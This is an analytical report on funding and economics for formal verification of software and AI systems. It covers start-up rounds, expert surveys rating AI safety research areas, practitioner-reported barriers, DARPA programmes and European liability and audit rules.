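Proofs about compiled programs are a partial answer. An attempt to prove that all of lean-zip, including the runtime, never misuses memory would have failed at the faulty addition. The trusted base would instead include the models of the processor and Linux, and Keles thinks that base is still huge. However, thousands of programs can share those models, so it is worth testing the models very thoroughly.

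### The expertise that is still scarce

Choosing a property takes knowledge of both the program and the mathematics. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Someone has to decide whether it must keep items in order, whether it may make one part wait for another, and what should happen when memory runs out. An agent can suggest answers but can't determine which ones the users need. Keles adds that the closer software is to its users, the less likely it is to have a mathematical definition of "correct". Such a definition more or less exists for a database but not for a screen layout.

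Modelling processors and operating systems and organising the agents also take specialists. The people who signed Anthropic's announcement include Dino Distefano, who helped create Infer, and Nickolai Zeldovich, an MIT professor known for verified systems. The Fermat agents made little lasting progress until they had a platform built by people who study formalisation. These projects show what a few experts can do with a lot of computing power, but they are weaker evidence of what a company without experts could do.

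How much AI reduces the total cost depends on whether programs can share a specification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specifying a program and reviewing the theorem make up 10% of the cost of a hand-made proof, and writing the proof makes up 90%. If AI makes the writing 100 times cheaper, the new cost as a share of the old one is

0.10 + 0.90/100 = 0.109

so the project becomes about nine times cheaper. Making the writing 1,000 times cheaper would hardly help further, because the first 10% would remain. But if thousands of programs share one specification, such as "never crashes", its cost per program almost disappears and nearly the full saving is available. Verification with shared specifications can therefore now grow with computing power, while a program that needs its own specification still has to wait for somebody who can write one.

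## How much money verified AI safety receives

In October 2026 &Truth, a company less than a year old, raised $70 million to automate proofs about software, nearly as much as Britain's ARIA set aside for its entire Safeguarded AI programme. Public funders and start-ups have announced at least $190 million since 2024 for verification connected with AI. Most of it pays for proofs about software, and about a fifth for checking individual answers from AI systems. Very little now goes to the original aim of guaranteed safe AI, which was to prove limits on harm. Experts who rated that aim in early 2025 disagreed sharply about it, and many doubted that another $10 million would achieve much.

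### Who has paid, and for what

The start-up figures in this table are money raised, which a company may take years to spend. Pounds are converted at an illustrative $1.30.

| Funder or company | Date | Amount | What it aims to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | 2024–2027 | £59m (about $77m) | AI behaviour at first, now mostly software and AI infrastructure |
| Theorem | January 2026 | $6m | Software |
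| Midas | February 2026 | $10m | AI behaviour, one answer at a time |
| Pramaana Labs | June 2026 | $27m | AI behaviour, one answer at a time |
| &Truth | October 2026 | $70m | Software |
| Sequent | November 2026 | $2.2m | Software, starting with blockchain contracts |
| Harmonic | 2024–2025 | $295m | Mainly mathematics |
| Axiom | 2025 | $64m | Mainly mathematics |

The first six rows total $192 million. Including Harmonic and Axiom would nearly triple that, but both companies set out to build AI systems that prove mathematical theorems. Sacra's *Axiom Math* lists verifying complex systems for industry and supplying AI developers with machine-checkable training rewards among the markets Axiom could expand into. Both companies' tools may well eventually help verification, but counting all of their funding as safety spending would be misleading.

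The total is a minimum because it leaves out Harmonic's and Axiom's later rounds, small grants to universities, and whatever AI companies spend on their own verification projects. One such project, Anthropic's with Theorem, would have cost about $3 million, nearly all of it for computing, on the assumptions used earlier to compare its costs with seL4's. The table also has no row for AI infrastructure. The closest work is research such as RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which recommends formal methods for the most critical components of data centres that run AI models. RAND funded that study from its operating income and philanthropic gifts.

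Some money is easy to count twice. The £59 million already includes ARIA's £20 million call for security software and the £18 million it moved from machine learning to tools. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports that &Truth's money came from "AI-safety and venture-capital leaders", whom the company did not name. If one of them was a philanthropic fund, the same dollars could also be counted in that fund's AI safety spending.

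The table leaves out two related announcements. Lucid Computing raised $13 million in November 2026 for what Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes as a receipt showing where an AI model ran. The receipt relies on security features in the hardware and doesn't prove that the model or its software behaves correctly. The New Lines Institute (2026) has only proposed an American research institute on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, at a cost of $80 to $100 million over five years.

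### Why investors choose software

Leaving out ARIA and the two mathematics companies, the start-ups in the table raised about $115 million, of which $78 million is for proving software correct. Some of the people involved have long been interested in AI safety. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth (TrustList, *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*), also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, backs Sequent (Dina 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*), whose tool searches for proofs that a program obeys its safety rules.

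Sequent will start with smart contracts, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026). These programs hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They suit the break-even model well because the owners bear most of the loss from a bug. They can lose their money within minutes and may have no way to get it back. Many of the rules are also easy to state. For example, nobody should be able to withdraw more than they deposited. A company selling proofs that an AI system can't cause a disaster would have a much harder time finding a customer, since most of the loss would fall on people who weren't party to the sale.

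Pramaana and Midas come closer to verifying AI behaviour. Pramaana's product compares an AI model's answer with the rules of a field such as tax, and returns the answer only if it can prove it correct, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). Suppose, as an invented example, that the law gives parents a credit of $2,000 for each child under 17. A couple has children aged 4, 9 and 17, and the model says their credit is $6,000. The rule is

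credit = $2,000 × number of children under 17 = $2,000 × 2 = $4,000

so the checker rejects the answer. Midas, which Chowdhry (2026) describes in *Midas*, likewise wants to prove outputs and the reasoning behind them correct before anyone relies on them.

As with the power-grid monitor, the model can be any size. But someone has to translate the tax code into logic first, and the checker can't verify that the couple gave the right ages. The checker also does little about the dangers that led people to propose guaranteed safe AI. An AI agent that gives correct tax advice might still misuse its access to the couple's bank account.

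ARIA's revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* still describes future AI systems that control safety-critical equipment with quantitative assurances, but nobody listed in the table has taken over the physical applications that ARIA dropped.

### Comparing this with other spending

Individual funders have given similar sums to other AI safety research. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of technical AI safety through a funding call that closed in April 2025. It had also given $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, *Expert Survey*, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. ARIA is one of that project's backers, so some of this money could also be counted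 twice.

Those three amounts come to about $85 million, less than half the total for verification. Safeguarded AI alone is larger than Open Philanthropy's $40 million call. The comparison leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies and many other grants, so it doesn't show that verification gets more money than the rest of AI safety. But it does make it hard to argue that funders have ignored verification. The case that they have neglected guarantees about AI behaviour is much stronger.

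AI development receives far more money than verification. SolveAI, a maker of coding tools with eleven employees, raised $50 million in its first eight months (Garfinkle, 2026, *SolveAI, at eight months old, raises $50 million*). That is more than Theorem, Midas, Pramaana and Sequent raised combined. Over three days in May 2026, Fortune reported rounds totalling $92 million for three little-known AI start-ups. The day after, it reported that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The $192 million for verification is about 0.02% of that valuation, though a valuation is what investors think a company is worth, not what it spends.

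Such percentages are striking, but a funder still needs to know how much good the next dollar would do. Suppose that the benefit of research in a field grows with the logarithm of its budget:

benefit = k × ln(budget)

where k measures how useful the field is. The benefit of a little extra money is then k ÷ budget. Say, with invented numbers, that monitoring AI agents receives $200 million and has a k of 100, so another $1 million yields about 0.5 units of benefit. Verification receives $10 million. If its k is 5, another $1 million there also yields about 0.5, and the funders have divided their money correctly. If its k is 20, the extra money yields about 2, or four times as much, and they should move money to verification. Verification has 5% of monitoring's budget in both cases. To tell them apart, a funder needs some estimate of k, and the most direct evidence available is what experts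 think.

### What experts thought in early 2025

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security. Most were authors of papers on the topics in question. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the categories they knew best and rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage.
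- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each statement.

| Area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 3–4 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
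| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Isolating the computers that run AI | 7 | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |
| Protecting models' parameters from theft | 4 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 31 |
| AI systems designed to be verifiable, including guaranteed safe AI | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |

Formal verification ranked low mainly because of its tractability rating. Its importance rating was close to "agree", and it would have ranked 19th if its tractability had matched that of monitoring AI agents. But the tractability question was about what money can do within two years, and methods that need experts are weakest over such a short period. The low rating could mean either that the approach doesn't work or that training enough people takes longer than two years.

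The precise rank means very little with so few raters. If one of the eleven had given formal verification a 5 for tractability instead of a 1, it would have risen ten places. Different people also rated different areas, so the ranking partly reflects how optimistic each group is about its own subject. The people who rated formal verification had chosen theory and provable safety as a category that matched their expertise. Their lukewarm ratings are therefore slightly stronger evidence against it, though raters in the other categories had presumably chosen subjects they liked too.

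The area that includes guaranteed safe AI had the widest disagreement in the whole survey. The published averages and variances are detailed enough to work out how the twelve raters must have answered the question about tractability:

| Rating for tractability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

So half of the raters thought that $10 million would bring significant progress, and a third thought it wouldn't. Two sets of answers on importance fit the published figures. In both, at least seven raters strongly agreed, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral. The average of 3.92 therefore combines the scores of raters who thought this work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster and raters who thought it would hardly help. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagreed in the same way in public. A funder who follows the average would adopt a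 position that hardly any of the raters held.

Experts were more positive about protecting the infrastructure around AI. In the survey, protecting parameters includes formally verifying how a system creates and stores its encryption keys. The raters thought this kind of work was important but doubted that $10 million would be enough, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years. These findings lend some support to ARIA's move towards infrastructure. The survey covered only work on AI models and their immediate surroundings, so it did not assess proving ordinary software correct, which is where most of the new money is going.

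It also closed before AI agents could write long proofs. Raters today might well be more optimistic about tractability, particularly for infrastructure, where people need proofs about software. Their views on guarantees about AI behaviour should change less, because writing the proofs was never the main obstacle there.

More recently, RAND consulted 23 experts on infrastructure. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. This is narrower than the question O'Brien and colleagues asked, and even a unanimous yes wouldn't show whether funders should pay for proofs about an AI system's behaviour.

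### Could the field use more money?

&Truth's $70 million would pay about 117 proof engineers for three years at an illustrative $200,000 a year each. If Kleppmann's guess that a few hundred people can write large software proofs is roughly right, one start-up could hire a large fraction of them with its first funding round. &Truth presumably plans to spend much of the money on computing and other staff, but it does need experts, and hiring existing ones doesn't add to their number. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, has become &Truth's "Chief Lean Officer" while keeping his role at the organisation that maintains Lean, and he says the company is hiring (Ullrich, 2026).

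Some funders seem to have money but no clear idea of how to spend it. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that several philanthropic organisations recently asked its author how they should fund formal methods to protect critical systems from AI-assisted hackers. The first two goals it recommends are to increase the number of experts worldwide and the number of critical systems each expert can secure. Training more people is also a priority for Atlas Computing, a non-profit that promotes AI-assisted verification. Both the post's author and Atlas have an interest in more funding for the field, yet neither simply asks for larger research budgets.

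ARIA's experience is less clear evidence for the same conclusion. It cancelled the £18 million machine-learning award because of AI progress, not because the applicants were bad. Its delay in naming teams for the security call might be due to a shortage of good teams or just a slow process.

Some capable teams could also have used more money. After CSIRO dropped the seL4 group, people familiar with the existing proofs were available, but there wasn't enough money to extend those proofs. So the field has lacked money to maintain and extend proofs while also lacking people for new projects. A funder who looked only at the number of experts would miss the shortage of money.

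O'Brien and colleagues describe a shortage of skilled researchers across the whole field of AI safety, not only in verification. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. These five seem to have thought that money could attract the right people to that area.

AI-written proofs change how much money verification can absorb, because computing can now do part of the work. Take the earlier example in which doubling a field's budget bought only 15% more specialist labour. Suppose that half of the budget now goes to computing, at a fixed price, and that

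output = √(computing × specialists)

Doubling the budget then doubles the computing and still adds 15% to the labour, so output grows by 52% (√(2 × 1.15) ≈ 1.52) instead of 15%. If the field also has years to train newcomers, so that doubling the budget brings in 74% more specialists, output grows by about 87%.

The formula assumes that computing can partly replace specialists, which is now true of writing proofs. It doesn't describe work on AI behaviour well, because people still have to devise the specifications and world models that progress depends on. A funder could probably spend tens of millions of dollars fairly quickly on proofs about existing software, using standards and tests that are already written. To spend the same amount well on guarantees about AI behaviour, the funder would first need to find applications like the power-grid controller, where engineers can define what counts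 as safe and have the data to check their model.

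## What practitioners say stops them, and which remedies have evidence

Specialists mostly say that few engineers use formal verification because they lack training and the tools are poor. Fewer blame the cost, but the surveys reach hardly anyone who rejected formal verification because of it. The best evidence for any remedy still comes from aviation, where proofs can replace compulsory tests. New tools for ordinary engineers have so far got them more interested in automatic checks than in proofs. Europe's new liability rules and America's new AI audits are too recent to have shown any effect.

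### What the surveys asked

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) received responses from 130 of the 170 prominent specialists invited. Each could choose up to 12 causes from a list to explain what limits industrial use. In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020), 216 people rated the difficulty of seven obstacles. Both surveys covered everything from light automatic checks to full proofs. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) focused on proving that programs meet their specifications. Its interviews with 30 people lasted about an hour each, and 29 were analysed.

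| Barrier | Garavel and colleagues: share who chose it | Gleirscher and Marmsoler: difficulty | Brugger and colleagues: interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and expertise | 71.5% | Second toughest | 19 of 29 |
| Immature or poorly maintained tools | 66.9% | Moderate to tough | 13 of 29 |
| Large systems or slow tools | 17.7% (too slow for the schedule) | Toughest | 16 of 29 |
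| Cost compared with benefit | 26.9% | Not on the list | 10 of 29 |
| Keeping proofs up to date | Not on the list | Least difficult | 12 of 29 |

Some of the differences come from the questions. Gleirscher and Marmsoler left cost off their list, but several respondents added it themselves. In the open interviews, ten of 29 people mentioned cost, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Ten is a minimum, because people who didn't mention cost may still think it matters.

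The surveys differ most on keeping proofs up to date. A likely reason is that many of the 216 respondents used automatic methods, where they could rerun a tool after each change. Brugger's interviewees more often had to repair their proofs, as seL4's maintainers do.

Eight of them also complained about unstable proofs, which can break after a trivial change. A solver searches for a proof by rules of thumb, and a small edit can send it down a path where it runs out of time, even though the property still holds. Suppose a project has 1,000 such proofs, and an edit has a 0.2% chance of upsetting each one. The chance that the edit breaks at least one proof is

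1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

so nearly every edit would create a repair job. Engineers can reduce the problem by splitting proofs into small parts and hiding irrelevant facts from the solver. But knowing where to split a proof takes some of the expertise that automation was supposed to save.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Nearly half of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed were students, mostly doctoral, and 17 of the 30 had helped develop tools they used. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, the main motive for using formal methods was private interest, and regulators were a minor one. Because these people like the subject, they know a lot about what makes proof difficult but can't say much about why a manager who doesn't share their interest turns it down.

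Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that people who hadn't used formal methods in practice rated the obstacles as less difficult, on average, than people who had. Respondents with up to three years' experience also called the obstacles tough less often than more experienced respondents did. Exaggerated fear of the difficulty therefore doesn't seem to be what stops people from using formal methods.

Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, interviewed seven engineers whose companies use Dezyne, a commercial tool that checks a design automatically and then generates code from it. Five of the seven thought people could assess the quality of complex systems without formal methods, compared with 42% of Garavel's specialists. All seven were sure that formal methods can bring products to market sooner. Most found that Dezyne could handle large systems because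 they could split a design into smaller components. Dezyne's maker, Verum, chose the candidates, and seven people are too few to support firm conclusions. Still, their answers suggest that working engineers may value the time saved more than researchers do, while considering formal methods less essential.

The largest collection of project results is also favourable. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, summarises a review of 62 industrial projects, 92% of which reported better quality. Only half reported how formal methods affected their costs, and of these, five times as many reported savings as increases.

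The cost result is shaky. *Verification and Formal Methods* (2009), an earlier draft of the review by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, found a view on cost in only 10% of 54 responses, and slightly more of those reported an increase than a saving. The eight projects added for the final review couldn't have raised that 10% to half on their own, so the team must also have obtained or reclassified answers about the earlier projects. About 85% of the final responses described staff who already had experience of formal methods, so the results provide little evidence about beginners.

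A more informative example is a direct comparison from the 1980s, when the chip maker Inmos was developing an arithmetic unit for its T800 processor in the conventional way. When Inmos realised how much testing the unit would need, it started a formal development in parallel. The formal version was ready at least three months sooner, at a time when each month's delay cost an estimated $1 million. People later found two bugs in the unit's microcode, one caused by a faulty translation program and the other introduced when somebody optimised the code by hand. Inmos had plenty of specialists nearby, at Oxford University, so this is good evidence that proof can save money when expertise is available.

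A shortage of trained people may also be a result of low demand. If employers expected formal proof to be profitable, more of them would train their own staff, as Amazon does, and more students would take the courses. Jane Street's programmers could presumably have learned formal methods, yet the firm declined to use them widely for 25 years. About 86% of the specialists in Garavel's survey thought formal methods would be profitable sooner or later, but only 35% chose economic studies of the return as one of the academic policies that would most help adoption. Managers who doubt the return might have chosen such studies much more often.

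### Tools for ordinary engineers

DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month programme to develop tools that let ordinary programmers and systems engineers use formal methods, so that fewer specialists are needed. The programme includes a team of attackers and a separate research centre that measures the results. BAE Systems received a $6 million contract under the programme in December 2024, according to ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024).

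BAE's researchers asked engineers who maintain electronic-warfare software which tools they would accept. The engineers had little interest in any tool that required learning a new specification or annotation language, so the researchers ruled out proof assistants from the start (Li, Lam and colleagues, *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*, 2026).

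They did try some tools that use annotations, to see how much work these would take. One test was a five-line piece of code that adds the numbers from 0 to 9 in a loop. To prove that the result is greater than 0, the researchers had to add seven lines of annotation. Some of these are loop invariants, facts that stay true on every pass. For example, if i is the next number to add and j is the total so far, an invariant could be

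j = i × (i − 1)/2

When the loop ends, i is 10, so j is 45, which is greater than 0. The tool also required an explanation of which variables the loop changes and why it eventually stops. Li and colleagues found it frustrating to explain things that any novice programmer could see.

Automatic analysers needed no annotations, but together they produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them about library code. Reading all the warnings at one minute each would take one person about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of work. The tools' results also differed. On a short test file with several known bugs, Facebook's Infer reported nothing, while IKOS gave 17 warnings but missed a memory leak that a third tool found.

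The engineers still preferred the automatic analysers. This was one team's experience, not a controlled study, and the researchers had not yet evaluated AI assistants for writing proofs. AI agents that can write long proofs about compilers could probably supply those seven lines. Specifying individual functions would be harder, because the software's written requirements described the whole system and none could be turned directly into a specification for a single function.

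Another PROVERS project avoids some of this work by starting from seL4, a component that specialists have already proved. SoS-VO's *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* describes how a team is combining seL4 with new verification tools and Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Boeing engineers with no training in formal methods worked in a similar way on the helicopter in DARPA's earlier HACMS programme. Their success is better evidence for building on proved components than any yet available for asking ordinary engineers to write proofs themselves.

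### Defence contracts and official advice

According to INSPECTA's description, large internet companies already use formal methods at scale, while defence companies still face barriers. Ray Richards of DARPA, who helped manage HACMS, gives an economic explanation in *Formal Methods at Scale*. The American government pays a company to develop a military system, then lets it sell the finished items at a reasonable profit. The company therefore benefits from a better design method only during development, not over the decades when the system is in use.

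Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proof adds $2 million to the cost of development, saves $1 million when engineers put the system together, and saves the government $5 million in later repairs. The country is $4 million better off, but development costs a net $1 million more, so a company competing on development price has a reason to leave the proof out.

Richards adds that nobody can know what an avoided flaw would have cost, and that companies are afraid to change engineering processes they see as a competitive advantage. He recommends that the government pay for large trials and revise certification rules to accept formal evidence. His explanation fits the break-even model better than the surveys' emphasis on training does, since better-trained engineers wouldn't change who keeps the savings.

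Official advice has been weaker. In February 2024 the White House published a report urging software makers to adopt memory-safe languages, and recommended formal methods as a further step. Chiari and colleagues take this recommendation, together with the aviation and railway standards, as a sign that formal methods are becoming established. But the report imposed no duty and offered no money. Later that year, American security agencies asked makers to publish plans for memory safety by the start of 2026, but did not ask for proofs. Putting languages first was sensible, because a memory-safe language prevents a whole class of errors for every programmer who uses it, and nobody has to write a proof.

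DARPA has since returned to graded assurance. Its *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (May 2026) asked for advice on how to match degrees of software resilience to the needs, costs and lifetimes of military missions. The Orange Book also graded systems, but few vendors reached the highest levels because buyers kept waiving the requirements. New levels would need funding and officials who insist on them.

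### European liability and security rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so injured people can claim compensation for a defect without showing that the maker was careless. It also covers damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not most business losses.

Under the directive, the maker of a verified program can still be liable if the program injures someone because its specification was wrong. Proof helps mainly by making failures rarer. It might also help the maker show that its software didn't cause an injury.

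The effect on demand depends on how much of the loss moves to the maker. In the earlier break-even example, a failure cost $30 million, of which the company bore $10 million, and it declined a proof that cost $3.3 million over ten years. The proof removed 1.5 percentage points of risk a year, so the company would buy it only if its own share of the loss were at least

$3.3 million ÷ (0.015 × 10) = $22 million

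Once a company has bought the better tests, even being liable for the whole $30 million wouldn't justify buying the proof, because the proof would avoid only $2.25 million of expected loss. Liability alone therefore gives companies a reason to test more. If AI also cuts the proof's ten-year cost to $0.7 million, the proof is clearly worth buying.

Makers can usually escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may become harder to use now that AI can attempt proofs about programs that nobody would have verified by hand. Courts have not yet considered this.

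The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU, could reward proof more directly. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and the full act applies from 11 December 2027, according to the Zephyr Project's *EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*. European bodies are writing 41 standards for the act. June Andronick explains in the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit abstracts that authorities will presume a product complies with the law if it follows the relevant standard. Operating system makers who follow the standard can also avoid an outside assessment.

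That saving is a form of certification credit, but makers can earn it without a proof. The draft standard for operating systems, ETSI's *prEN 304 626 V1.0.1*, went out for comment while Andronick's additions on formal verification still awaited final approval. When she began, most of the other standards didn't mention formal verification either. She expects the additions to set seL4 apart from its rivals, but they will do so commercially only if customers care about the difference or some requirement is hard to meet by cheaper means.

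### Audits of AI companies

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed, under a voluntary accord on AI, to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines do not specify what evidence the auditors will accept, so the standards could allow proofs, though nothing in the deadlines favours proofs over other evidence.

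Proofs would suit some controls well. Suppose a company promises that no employee can copy a model's parameters without a second person's approval. A tester could try some combinations of employees and requests, but a solver could check every request the access policy covers, as Amazon's Zelkova does for its customers' files. The auditor would still have to confirm that the company enforces the policy and that nobody can get around it. If the company instead promises that its model doesn't deceive people, the auditor has no adequate specification to check the model against and must rely on tests and monitoring.

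The standards could easily repeat the mistake of the early European draft by listing particular tests and not accepting a proof in their place. A company with a proof would then have to pay for both. Copying the aviation rule would avoid this, but it would create much demand for proofs only if the tests were compulsory and expensive, and a voluntary accord may not make them so.

### Paying for tools that everyone uses

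Specialists disagree about who should turn research tools into dependable products. In the survey by Garavel and colleagues, 36% wanted universities to stop at prototypes and leave the rest to industry. Another 38% wanted universities to do the work because they thought the market was too small for most companies. Li and colleagues ran into the result of this uncertainty when they looked for tools to use on the electronic-warfare software. Few academic papers linked to their tools, and many of those links were dead. One of the 13 tools on the team's final list had last been updated in 2017.

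The Lean Focused Research Organization is one attempt to fill this gap. It is a non-profit, started in 2023 with philanthropic money, that employs full-time engineers to improve the proof assistant Lean for all its users. The economic case is easy to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 engineers cost $200,000 a year each, or $4 million in total, and that 500 specialists use the tool. If each specialist also costs $200,000 a year and saves two working weeks out of 50, the saving is

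500 × (2/50) × $200,000 = $4 million

so the engineers have paid for themselves. But no single user would spend $4 million to save $8,000, and a company that tried to charge for the tool would drive some users to free alternatives.

Since then, AI agents have used Lean for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the port of CompCert, and the start-up &Truth has hired one of Lean's main developers. It is hard to tell how much of this success the organisation caused, because Lean began at Microsoft in 2013, volunteers had already built a large library of mathematics for it, and AI companies became interested in proofs at about the same time. Better maintenance probably made it easier for those companies to build on Lean, which would make this one of the cheaper remedies.

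Shared funding could be as useful for the models of Linux and processors that proofs about compiled programs depend on. If a funder paid specialists to test and maintain a few such models, later teams could spend their time on the programs they wanted to verify.
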